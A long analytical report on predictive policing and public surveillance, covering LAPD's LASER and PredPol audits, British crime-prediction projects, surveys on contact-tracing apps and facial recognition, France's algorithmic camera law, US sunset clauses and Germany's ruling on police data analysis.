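In 2017 the police changed the scoring for guns and violence to five points for each recent incident or arrest. Personnel told auditors that a "quality contact" was a street interview connected with a gun, but no document defined the term. Officers who sought out someone on the list could therefore add to that person's points through such a contact. Each area was supposed to list at least 12 people, regardless of how dangerous they were.

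The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's audit, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), found that many officers ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest. Some areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes.

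The written guidance allowed officers to stop people on the list and stated that "in many situations" such stops should be constitutional and legal. The inspector general recommended changing this to all situations. Four of the eight areas that the auditors visited did not write to the people they had listed. People cannot challenge a list they don't know about, and the department had no appeal process anyway.

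### What the patrol records could not show

The evidence that Operation LASER reduced crime came mainly from Justice & Security Strategies, a research company that had helped design the program and received about $413,000 from its budget. The company reported that homicides in the first area fell by 56%, from 36 to 16, but this figure covers only that area and a single year.

The inspector general's office looked at more recent figures and found that violent crime fell by 5% in the LASER zones and by 4% outside them between 2017 and 2018. In six of the 13 areas it compared, the zones did no better than the rest. More than half the recorded patrol time came from vehicles that were not in service. The police counted these because a parked patrol car may deter crime, but three zones included police buildings where officers parked their cars.

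PredPol's records were also unreliable. One tracking system recorded 3,877 hours of patrol in the Devonshire area in 2018, while the other recorded 901. About 74% of visits to PredPol's squares in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, probably because many officers were only driving through. The inspector general could not tell whether either programme reduced crime.

Short visits may also mean little intrusion. Most people on the chronic offender list had few contacts with the police, and officers who went to check on them usually didn't find them. The auditors could connect only one complaint and one lesser use of force to the list. MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* reports a critic's objection that the review did not account for harm to the people targeted and their communities. The objection has some force, because police records capture such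 harm poorly and people can't complain about being on a list they have never heard of.

The auditors also compared the list with arrests for violent crime. Latinos made up 53% of active chronic offenders and 49% of those arrested, while Black people made up 31% and 34%. This suggests that the list added little racial imbalance beyond what was already in the arrests, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair.

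### Three closures in Los Angeles

The LAPD suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, after civil liberties groups criticised it at a public meeting. The city's Police Commission ordered the inspector general's review in the same month, so the audit's findings cannot explain the suspension, and public pressure is the more likely cause. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reports that the public did not learn of the suspension until March 2019.

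The police ended the rest of Operation LASER in April 2019, a month after the audit and one day after commissioners questioned the programme's effectiveness. Their spokesman said the data had been inconsistent and that police leaders recognised the concerns of commissioners and the public. Chief Michel Moore still argued that the programmes had helped produce the lowest crime rates in years. The audit and public pressure worked together, since the audit identified specific failures and campaigners made sure that commissioners asked about them.

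The department used PredPol for another year. In April 2020, according to BuzzFeed News, Moore told staff that the police would stop using it because of the financial crisis caused by COVID-19. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited community organising, which had included a letter from 450 academics the previous October. The inspector general had reported in 2019 that the department was getting PredPol for free, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore as citing projected costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Both could be true if the department expected to start paying.

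The pandemic explains the timing well, but not why PredPol was among the cuts. A police chief who has to save money will find it easier to give up software that the public dislikes and auditors cannot show to be effective. KQED quotes someone as saying that after ten years and enough public pressure, ending the contract was an easy decision.

The LAPD continued to choose people for special attention. Courthouse News reports that Moore wanted officers to return to tracking people on parole or recently released from jail. This is an improvement in one respect, because parole follows a conviction and has legal conditions, whereas an analyst could add someone to the old list after a detective's verbal suggestion.

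The department's new approach, "data-informed community-focused policing", also drew criticism. Bhuiyan (2021), in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, reported that it shared many of the old programmes' flaws. Inverse's *LAPD’s new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* made the same charge, relying on documents that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had published. These documents are more direct evidence about LASER and PredPol than about their successor, but the concern is reasonable because renaming a programme does not change the crime records that guide patrols.

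Moore reportedly called the old programme an experiment. ABC7's *LAPD drops program that sought to predict crime amid bias accusations* quotes Pete White, a community organiser, who objected to the word. Researchers normally need people's consent before experimenting on them, but the police had not asked for it and had not told many of them that they were on the list.

### What a better tool would fix

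Some of these failures were technical. Chicago could have updated its scores, and Los Angeles could have kept its own parking lots out of its patrol figures. A more accurate model would also have put fewer people on a list by mistake. These fixes would not have stopped Chicago's prosecutors from receiving scores without guidelines, or given anyone in Los Angeles a right of appeal.

The developers of Chicago's list claimed that it had improved greatly by 2015, with 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people becoming involved in gun violence, as victims or offenders, within 18 months. If so, 284 of the 400 were not involved. On those figures, the police could reasonably offer all 400 help in leaving a gang, because an unnecessary offer does little harm, but they could not justify harsher charges for all of them. Saunders and colleagues make the general point that mistaken predictions matter little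 if the police response is cheap and benign, but a great deal if it is invasive.

Critics sometimes rely too heavily on poor accuracy. Thomas reports that in 2023 The Markup checked more than 23,000 predictions that PredPol's software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. This rate isn't comparable with the 4.2% in Los Angeles, because The Markup counted the share of predictions that came true, whereas the Los Angeles researchers counted the share of crimes that fell inside a predicted square. The Los Angeles software chose about 8,700 squares on the days officers used its maps, and 81 crimes occurred in them, so even in the most successful trial, at most 1% of predictions came true.

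A forecast can justify patrolling a map square where crime is unlikely, provided crime is even less likely elsewhere. But an officer who stops a pedestrian because the software chose that square has almost no evidence against that person, so the same forecast may not justify questioning them.

Proof that a tool does not work matters even to someone who treats privacy as a side constraint, a limit that benefits cannot override. If the police gain nothing from an intrusion, they have no case for it, and nobody needs to decide how much privacy is worth. But showing that a tool works does not settle whether the police should use it. Campaigners who argue only that predictions fail may have little to say when a better model arrives. Solved cases similarly helped San Diego's police get their streetlight cameras back.

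In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago presented a better model and reported that it forecast crimes a week ahead with about 90% accuracy. The Los Angeles Times called the findings promising but expected them to meet with scepticism in a city where critics had long opposed predictive algorithms. The researchers also used the model to study the police, and found signs that officers responded more strongly to rising crime in wealthy neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

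### Britain's crime map and homicide project

Kent Police, which had taken part in the 2013 accuracy tests, stopped using PredPol in 2018. A senior officer told the *Financial Times* that the software was good at predicting where crime would occur, but that it was harder to show that the police had used the predictions to reduce crime. Thomas cites a count of at least 14 British forces that had used or considered predictive technology by 2021. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK counted 32 forces that had used it to make predictions about places and 11 that had used it to make predictions about people.

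Amnesty argued that these tools send more police to poor and Black communities because they learn from records of past policing, including stops and searches. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public expects officers to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. This is a good defence of maps based on victims' reports, but a weaker one of maps that use stops and searches, because the police decide where those take place.

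In August 2025 the British government announced an interactive crime map for England and Wales, to be ready by 2030. It offered £4 million for prototypes, due by April 2026. The map is meant to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely, so that officers can arrive before they happen. It would combine records from the police, councils and social services, including information about how known offenders behave. This would make it more intrusive than PredPol, which used no information about individuals. A family that asked social services for help might not expect its records to influence where the police patrol.

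In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study of whether data could identify people likely to kill. Officials first called it the homicide prediction project and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch said that the police had shared records on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims and people without convictions, and that the data covered mental health, addiction and self-harm.

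The ministry replied that the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction. It wanted to better assess the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence, and it promised to publish a report. Probation officers already have to make these judgements, and a mistake can lead to a death, so there is a strong case for finding out whether better data would help.

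Testing a model before using it is also better than what happened in Chicago, where the police used several versions that nobody had evaluated. But the defence that the project is only research addresses only what officials do with the predictions. Officials have already shared the data, so a person who once told a police officer about self-harm loses some privacy even if the model is never used outside the ministry. Statewatch and the ministry also disagree about whose records are involved, which an independent auditor with access to the dataset could settle.

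The European Union has banned some predictions of whether a person will commit a crime, and Germany's constitutional court has limited police data analysis, but neither decision binds Britain. In January 2026 the British government promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national centre to develop and test tools. The centre could run trials like the one in Los Angeles to find out whether using a forecast reduces crime, but those trials could not settle whether the police should have a family's social services records.

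## Surveys and experiments: what people accept in exchange for a benefit

Field trials can show whether a forecast reduces crime, but not whether people would accept the intrusion it involves. Researchers use surveys and experiments to study acceptance. These can also suggest whether people treat privacy as a firm limit, like Nozick's side constraints, or as something they will give up for a large enough benefit.

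### Telling a price from a bar

In a choice experiment, people choose between versions of a system whose features vary at random. *Strategies to increase downloads of COVID–19 exposure notification apps* reports an experiment in which people made ten choices, each between two hypothetical apps. One app might detect 95% of contacts with infected users but track the user's location, while the other detects 60% and collects no location data. The apps also differed in how often they gave false alerts, what personal details they asked for, who saw the data, and whether users received a payment. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much extra accuracy makes up for location tracking.

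The usual analysis gives each feature a weight and adds the weights up, as in the formula B(x) − w·P(x) given earlier. This can make it look as if everyone would give up privacy for a large enough benefit, even when some people would refuse whatever the benefit. Suppose that 20 people in 100 would never accept location tracking and the other 80 don't care about it. If two apps differ only in tracking, the 80 split evenly, so 60 people choose the app without tracking and 40 choose the app with it. A mild dislike of tracking among all 100 could produce the same result. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by making the tracking app much better and seeing who still refuses, or by estimating each person's preferences separately, as Jonker, de Bekker-Grob and colleagues (2020) did with 900 Dutch respondents in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*.

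A vignette experiment is simpler. Researchers describe a situation, change some of the details between groups of respondents, and compare the answers.

### What Americans wanted from a contact-tracing app

Kaptchuk, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *How good is good enough for COVID19 apps?*, ran two vignette surveys with 4,615 Americans in total. In the first, 789 people read about an app that would help fight the virus, so they heard about the benefit before any drawback. Some then read that the app was perfectly accurate, perfectly private, or both. Others read that it might miss exposures, give false alarms, or leak data to an employer, a technology company, the government or a non-profit.

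Between 70% and 80% of respondents said they would install a perfect app, compared with 50–60% in earlier surveys that did not specify the app's accuracy or privacy. Some of those who declined had read about an app with no privacy risk, so a refusal doesn't always mean that someone finds the privacy risk unacceptable.

Respondents could also answer that it depended on the risk. About 31% said this about errors, but only 17% said it about leaks. People who weigh leaks against a benefit should want to know how likely leaks are, so fewer people seem to have weighed leaks this way than errors. But someone who doesn't care about leaks would also answer without asking about the risk. The researchers counted "it depends" as a yes in their statistical models, which hides the difference between weighing a harm against the benefit and ruling it out.

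People who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 had more than five times the odds of accepting an app that made errors, compared with people who did not. They were not detectably more willing to accept an app that leaked data. If people treated privacy only as something to trade for a benefit, we might expect those with more at stake to accept more errors and more leaks. The estimate for leaks is very imprecise, so this result is at most a hint that people treat privacy differently.

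In the second survey, Kaptchuk and colleagues varied the size of the benefit for 3,826 online workers. Some respondents read that 30 in 1,000 people without the app would catch the virus in the next year, and that a smaller number of users would. Each additional percentage-point cut in infections raised the odds of installing the app by about 5%. If 25% of people would install an app at one level of benefit, cutting infections by another ten points would raise that to about 35%. Most people said they would install an app that halved the infection rate. Respondents had considered the risk of a leak before they saw the benefit, and their view of that risk still affected their answers, so on average they seemed to weigh privacy against the benefit.

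In June 2020, Zhang, Kreps and colleagues asked roughly 2,000 American adults whether they supported nine surveillance measures (*Americans' perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). Temperature checks had 62% support and more human contact tracing had 57%, but only 42% supported the government encouraging everyone to use an app. The least popular measure was letting health workers see the card payments of infected people.

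Each person also read a news article about one app whose six features varied at random, and smartphone owners rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to download it. Storing the data on phones instead of a central server raised the rating by 5.4 points. The article explained that this protected the data better but gave health officials less to work with. None of the other features, including whether the app had an expiry date, made a statistically significant difference. People may care little about expiry dates, or they may have missed or disbelieved that detail, as many did with others. For example, 31% thought the app would send them the names of infected people, although the article said it would not identify anyone by name.

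On consent, 58% of respondents in Zhang and colleagues' survey wanted users to choose whether to share a positive test result, while 36% were willing to decide for others as well as themselves and thought the government should require everyone with a smartphone to use the app.

### Who receives the data

Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, asked British respondents to choose between two apps. The respondents preferred a centralised National Health Service (NHS) system to a decentralised one, whereas Americans liked the centralised design less. Reminding some of the British respondents about data breaches beforehand made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that trust in the NHS eased people's worries about privacy.

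Americans also cared who might see their data. Only 23% of Kaptchuk and colleagues' respondents said they would install an app that might leak their location to their employer. Respondents were most comfortable with leaks to a non-profit organisation. Someone who agrees to give data to a health service may therefore not agree to give it to the police. If function creep adds a new recipient, a survey about the original one doesn't show whether people would accept the change.

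Some people will also accept less privacy in return for an unrelated benefit. According to *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*, a review of earlier experiments, payments and extras such as priority testing can persuade more people to download an app. Payments may mostly attract people who didn't mind the intrusion but hadn't bothered to install the app, so their effect doesn't prove that everyone would give up privacy for enough money.

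### Singapore after the broken promise

After Singapore disclosed in January 2021 that the police could demand TraceTogether data, some users limited their use of the app, according to RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt's Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021). The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021) described people who felt betrayed and deleted it. Neither report shows how many people reacted in these ways.

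Huang, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools After the COVID-19*, interviewed 4,097 patients and visitors at a large Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. They scored how negative people's words were when describing their concerns. The words were most negative in January 2021, yet by mid-February more than 90% of older respondents and more than 80% of younger ones were using the contact-tracing app or token.

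The disclosure was probably not the only reason for the low scores, because they had already fallen after the government announced that people would need TraceTogether to enter public places. That requirement also explains why use kept rising. The researchers interviewed different people each month, so they could not measure how any one person's opinion changed.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, surveyed the same 626 TraceTogether users in January and February 2021 and again that August. People who trusted the government more in the first survey had fewer privacy concerns in the second. Perceived benefits had a much larger effect (estimated at 0.53) than privacy concerns (−0.07) on whether people meant to keep using TraceTogether voluntarily.

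The first survey took place after the disclosure, so it can't show how much trust the government had already lost, and it left out people who had never joined. The broken promise may therefore have mattered more than the results suggest. A stronger test would start before the promise is broken and follow the same people afterwards. Researchers in Britain used a similar design for *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, asking about trust in government and use of the NHS app in three survey waves.

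Kang and colleagues also interviewed 12 users in 2022. A 24-year-old woman said she had felt betrayed by the disclosure, while a 56-year-old man thought only criminals needed to worry. Another woman explained that she could leave her token at home, where it could not trace her; she would still count as a user in the enrolment figures.

### Police cameras and data sharing in recent surveys

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked separately how beneficial and how concerning people found each of eight uses of AI. For facial recognition in policing, 91% saw a benefit and 39% were concerned, so at least 30% must have held both views. The researchers also subtracted each person's level of concern from their level of perceived benefit, and the average for this use was clearly positive. But subtracting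 treats concern as something a benefit can offset. Someone who sees a large benefit but thinks the police have no right to scan faces would still score zero or above.

In the same survey, 83% of respondents were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. The question, as the institute reports it, did not include any benefit to the public, and people who were concerned about the sharing may not oppose it.

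The British Home Office surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). Asked in general terms, 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Respondents then read short scenarios that explained what the police were trying to do. In one, officers compared a crime-scene picture of a suspect with a police database, and 97% found this acceptable at least sometimes. The 33-point difference shows how much the wording matters, but it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, because the two questions offered different answer options.

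The survey's best evidence about absolute objections concerns live facial recognition, in which a camera scans everyone who passes and looks for people on a police watchlist. About 8% of respondents said it was never acceptable to use it to find suspects. When the researchers asked this group about specific offences, 54% accepted it for murder and 52% for terrorism. Only 30% of the group, or between 2% and 3% of all respondents, still rejected it for every offence.

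Many people who say "never" may therefore mean "not for ordinary crimes". They could still hold privacy as a side constraint, since even Nozick left open whether a catastrophe could override one. But the camera scans just as many faces when the watchlist includes only murder suspects, and respondents may not have considered this when they made an exception.

None of these researchers randomly varied whether people heard about the benefit or the privacy risk first, so we don't know how much the usual order, with the benefit first, affects opinion. Zhang and colleagues came closest by asking a random half of their respondents about their own experience of COVID-19 before asking about the app, which made no detectable difference. In Singapore, Huang and colleagues ended each interview with a two-minute explanation of the purpose and benefits of contact-tracing tools, after which the share willing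 to use one rose from 77% to 90%. Everyone heard the explanation, so with no comparison group, we can't rule out that some people wanted to please the interviewer.

More recent surveys suggest that Britons have become warier of AI in general. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, and only 37% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. Global Government Forum's *License to build* also reports concern about the power and profits of companies that supply AI to public services. TechRound describes polling from December 2025 in which 89% wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers.

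### Saying yes and doing it

Both groups of American researchers warned that people may overstate their willingness to install an app. *Health Care Students' Knowledge of and Attitudes, Beliefs, and Practices* cites a survey of 1,849 adults in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States, in which 74.8% said they would install or keep a contact-tracing app. The evaluation of England's app described earlier put its adoption at 28%. Differences between countries and a lack of suitable phones probably don't explain the whole gap.

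People may fail to use a contact-tracing app for reasons other than privacy, such as forgetting or losing interest when infections fall. Use also doesn't reliably show consent where people needed the app or a token to enter a shop, as in Singapore.

### Whose consent a majority can give

People who say they would download a voluntary app are answering for their own data, but people who say the police may use live facial recognition are also answering for everyone else who walks past the camera. Survey respondents can't consent on behalf of those passers-by, however many of them approve.

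Survey respondents may also face less risk than the people their answers are taken to represent. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 39% of the public. The 57% figure is less precise because only 198 Black people took part. In the Home Office survey, Black respondents were more likely to oppose the technology. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all.

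People who object can avoid the cameras only by staying away. About 17% told the Home Office they would consider avoiding an area with live facial recognition or spending less time there, and another 4% said they would avoid it completely. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say either. Avoiding a camera may be easy at a festival but much harder at the railway station or hospital someone uses.

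Supporters can fairly reply that no government could act if every citizen had a veto, and that victims of crime have interests too. Elected politicians may sometimes be justified in approving cameras that a minority rejects. But they would then be relying on their authority to make laws, not on the minority's consent. They should explain why the intrusion is necessary and how the law protects the people most affected.

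## Legal evidence: expiry dates, approval rules, court rulings and bans

Politicians who approve surveillance that a minority rejects can at least write protections for that minority into the law. They can set a date on which the power ends, require agencies to get permission before they buy equipment, or ban some uses altogether. Courts can strike down a law that intrudes too far. These measures matter most when the people running a system would rather not revisit the constraints they set aside.

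### France's Olympic cameras

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters must win a vote to keep the power, so opponents don't need to win a vote to end it.

A French law of May 2023 authorised algorithmic video surveillance ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics, with a sunset clause under which the power was due to expire on March 31, 2025. Software analyses live pictures from street cameras and drones and alerts the person watching the screens to eight kinds of event: someone entering a forbidden area, movement in the wrong direction, dense crowds, sudden crowd movements, abandoned objects, firearms, fires, and people who have fallen. The law barred facial recognition and links to other databases of personal data.

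Opposition members of the National Assembly challenged the law before it took effect, partly because the experiment would continue for more than six months after the Games. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld it in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* (2023). The Council reasoned that although the software doesn't change what the cameras record, it greatly increases how much anyone can learn from the pictures, so the law needed special safeguards. It found the law's safeguards sufficient. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to give reasons for each use and could authorise it for at most a month at a time. Prefects could authorise the software only for sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, and a risk to property was not enough. The Council added that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the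 reasons for it no longer apply.

The Council also told Parliament that, once the experiment ended, it would have to consider the evaluation and weigh how well the software prevented disorder against its intrusion into private life before making the system permanent. In principle, this deferral was sound, because Parliament would spend less than two years gathering evidence it could not have had in 2023 and would then decide.

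### An evaluation that settled nothing

An independent committee's evaluation reached Parliament in January 2025. Riotton (2025), who was responsible for examining the security part of a later bill for the National Assembly, reviewed the findings in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux*. The software was fairly good at detecting intrusions, wrong-way movement and crowds. It was much less consistent with abandoned objects and firearms, and the national railway, SNCF, reported 62% false positives. It did very badly at detecting fires and people who had fallen. It mistook headlights, flashing emergency lights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise or sunset for fires.

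Riotton gives several reasons why the test was inconclusive. Engineers had little time to adjust the software, the state tried products from only two companies, and most of the events were short. The Games also had so many police officers, about 30,000 a day on average, that they needed the software less. These explanations are plausible, but the last would also apply to the next Olympics and to most other events that a government considers dangerous enough to justify the cameras.

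The committee thought the operators had largely followed the rules on procedure and data. But prefects sometimes published their authorisations late, in some cases after surveillance had begun, which left people no time to challenge it in court. Many of the posters telling the public about the software were A4 sheets, and committee members noticed that even people who knew about the experiment walked past them. Riotton liked a suggestion to require posters of about 84 by 119 centimetres, which came from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the system.

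She concluded that the mixed results were a reason to continue. The Sénat's own review had reached a similar view, finding the results too limited to justify either keeping the system or abandoning it. Under this reasoning, good results justify keeping a system and unclear results justify extending the test, so only clearly bad results can end an experiment. The results for fires and falls were clearly bad, yet the bill that Riotton was examining extended the experiment on the same terms.

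### From 2025 to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the experiment to March 2027 through a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no connection with the original bill. The Council did not decide whether the surveillance was still constitutional. The power had already expired by then, so the sunset clause took effect, but only because the government had put the extension in the wrong bill.

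The government then put the extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, with a new end date of December 31, 2027, more than two years before those Games. In a committee debate recorded by the Assemblée nationale, Riotton defended the date by saying that an experiment should not go on forever. The constitution allows experimental laws only for a limited time, so a longer extension might have been easier to challenge. The Senate adopted the final text on February 5, 2026 (Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2026)).

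Within months the government sought another three years through a security bill known as RIPOST. The Assembly's law committee deleted the extension in June. K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement n° CL513*, objected to the later end date and to the wider range of places where the police could use the software. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° CL318*, argued that evaluations had shown the software was ineffective. In July members adopted the government's *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026), which restored the article with an end date of December 31, 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on August 14, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

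Under the bill for the Winter Olympics, the government was to provide a new evaluation by September 30, 2027. Parliament extended the experiment more than a year before that evaluation was due, so it could not have known whether the software had improved. In 2023, the Council had instructed legislators to weigh the evidence when deciding whether to make the system permanent. Each extension postponed that decision, so the instruction did not clearly prevent Parliament from extending the experiment before the evaluation.

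The RIPOST law also weakened two of the safeguards the Council had relied on in 2023. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the police may now use the software around buildings and public places that are permanently at risk, not just at events. A minister will decide which buildings qualify. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and a prefect can renew it for as long as the threat continues. La Quadrature du Net expects this to make some of the surveillance almost permanent, and notes that officials have already judged the risk serious enough at Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards. The group opposes the system, but its worry follows from the text, because a railway station, unlike a concert, may be a possible target for as long as it stands.

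Lawmakers have also tried to allow similar software for another purpose. In January 2026 a committee adopted *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026), which would allow algorithmic surveillance in shops until the end of 2031, solely to prevent theft. Three years earlier, the Council had counted the exclusion of risks to property in the Olympic law's favour. La Quadrature du Net reports that Midy's bill has stalled and that negotiators from both chambers kept the idea out of the RIPOST law. If Parliament passes the bill, this will be function creep in the ordinary sense. It will not meet Koops's stricter definition, because everyone involved can see that the purpose is new.

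### American powers that keep being renewed

The United States has a longer record with sunset clauses. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which gave investigators wider surveillance powers. Congress set 16 of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, including section 215, which let the government demand business records in national security investigations.

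Section 215 of the Patriot Act is the best American evidence that an expiry date can force lawmakers to restore a constraint. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency had been using the section to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The power was due to expire in June 2015, and its supporters could not get enough votes to renew it unchanged. Congress let it lapse briefly, then passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. In March 2020 the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal and section 215 expired, although investigators could still use it in cases they had already opened.

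The expiry date was only one of the causes. Congress had renewed the power several times while most Americans did not know how the government was using it. Snowden's disclosures gave legislators a reason to object, and a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the law had never authorised the bulk collection. The deadline helped because objectors could get what they wanted by voting against renewal. Without it, they would have needed a majority in both chambers and probably the president's signature.

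Congress created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 and renewed it each time it was due to expire, in 2012, in 2018 and, after a short extension, in April 2024. Section 702 lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The government also collects Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI can search them. In the 2024 debate, an amendment to require a warrant before officials searched for an American's messages failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The 2024 law tightened some of the FBI's rules but widened the range of companies the government can order to help. It set the next expiry date for April 2026.

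Supporters of section 702 have a fair argument for renewal, since a sudden lapse could cut off intelligence about an attack. But that risk makes the deadline a weaker check as it approaches. Legislators who would like a warrant rule must be willing to let the whole power lapse to get it, and most are not. Their choice resembles the one between a central database and nothing in the earlier theoretical example. An expiry date works better when legislators have time to consider narrowing the power as well as renewing it or letting it expire.

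### Permission before purchase

Since 2016, more than 20 American cities and counties have passed ordinances that require an agency to get permission before it buys surveillance equipment. Many are based on a model from the American Civil Liberties Union. The agency usually has to explain what the technology does, publish rules for its use, hold public meetings and win a vote of the elected council. San Diego's ordinance follows this pattern.

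The process starts only if the agency recognises that it has something to declare. Meg Young and colleagues studied Seattle's 2017 ordinance and compared it with laws in five other cities. They found notable cases in which city employees did not realise that the surveillance technologies they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. A licence plate reader, for example, uses software to turn a photograph into text, but an official may see it as just a camera. The council may then approve the equipment without asking how often the software misreads plates.

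New York's POST Act of 2020 is weaker because it requires the police to disclose their surveillance tools but not to get approval for them. The police must publish a policy for each technology and take public comments, and an inspector general audits whether they follow the policies. In 2022, the inspector general found that the department had generally published what the law required, but had grouped different tools under a single policy and reused the same general language across policies. If one policy for "cameras" covers both a fixed camera in a station and a drone, the public might not learn that the police own a drone, and an auditor has no specific rule to check the drone against.

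Police in New Orleans got round a rule on facial recognition without buying anything. In 2022 the city council relaxed a ban on the technology and let officers use it to look for suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a picture to a state centre, where trained staff would check any match, and the department had to report its use to the council. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that a private non-profit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on its own network of more than 200 cameras since 2023. Its system scanned passers-by and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police made dozens of arrests with its help and left this use out of their reports to the council.

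The police superintendent had paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they were lawful. The ordinance was supposed to limit what officers could learn from facial recognition, and the effect on a passer-by was the same whoever owned the camera. Project NOLA's supporters could still point to arrests for serious crimes, and the camera owners had a right to film the street outside their doors. A rule that covers the use of information as well as the purchase of equipment would be harder to avoid. Enforcing it would still depend on someone discovering violations, which took journalists about two years in New Orleans.

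Councils may also approve things that the people under surveillance would reject. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" for cases such as public cameras, where nobody can ask each person individually. A randomly chosen, representative group would hear from different sides, then decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Since neither the police nor the council would choose the members, an assembly might ask harder questions than a council that depends on police support. But nobody has yet tested the idea, and a majority vote in the assembly still wouldn't mean that people who object to a camera had consented to it.

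### The proportionality test

Courts in Europe usually decide whether an intrusion is lawful by applying the proportionality test, which asks four questions in order:

1. Does the measure pursue a legitimate aim?
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve that aim?
3. Is it necessary, or would a less intrusive measure work as well?
4. Is the intrusion proportionate to what the measure achieves?

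The first three questions can rule out a measure however large its benefit. The fourth weighs the benefit against the intrusion, but courts often attach conditions, such as letting the police use a very intrusive power only when someone's life or freedom is in danger. The test therefore falls between Nozick's side constraints and simple cost-benefit analysis.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the test to police data analysis on February 16, 2023. Hesse's police had been using software from the American company Palantir to combine information from separate police databases and find connections between people, places and events. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but was not yet using such a system. Both laws allowed automated analysis to prevent certain serious crimes, with hardly any limits on the data or the method.

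The court accepted that the laws had a legitimate aim and that the analysis was suitable and necessary, but the laws failed on the fourth question. The police had collected the data lawfully, but the court held that analysing it automatically is a further intrusion because it can produce new knowledge about people. Police files also contain the names of victims, witnesses and people who only reported something. Suppose a woman reports a burglary and later witnesses a fight outside a bar. Neither record reveals much about her, but software that combines them with her neighbours' records might make her look like part of a criminal group.

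The court then held that if a law lets the police analyse almost any data with almost any method, they may do so only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when there are specific signs of a danger. If the law limits the kinds of data and the method, so that the analysis reveals less, the police may use it in less serious situations. Legislators must write the main limits into the law themselves and can't leave all the limits to the police or the software supplier.

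The ruling voided Hamburg's provision. Hesse could keep using its software under temporary restrictions until the end of September 2023, and its parliament passed a new law that summer. Bavaria began using Palantir's software in 2024 under its own law, which civil rights campaigners challenged in the constitutional court in 2025. In Baden-Württemberg, the police signed a contract with Palantir in March 2025, before any law allowed them to use the software. The state parliament passed the necessary law that November.

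The court restored a binding limit on this kind of analysis, and more states began using it afterwards. The ruling allowed for this because it set conditions for a law on police data analysis rather than forbidding the practice, so a state that wanted the software could draft a law to fit. If the police follow the new rules, residents have better protection than they had before 2023. Baden-Württemberg's politicians were in a weaker position, though, because they were debating limits on a system that the state had already agreed to pay for.

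The test can also lead a court to strike down a measure entirely, as France's Constitutional Council did on the same day that it upheld most of the RIPOST law. Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the measure was a ban on social media for children under 15. The Council accepted that protecting children was a legitimate aim, but found that the ban treated every platform and every child alike and was not necessary, suitable or proportionate. Every user would also have had to prove their age, and the law lacked sufficient detail on how to protect their privacy when they did. The lawyers' union SAF (2025) reports that in June 2025 the Council also rejected the use of algorithmic "black boxes" against organised crime.

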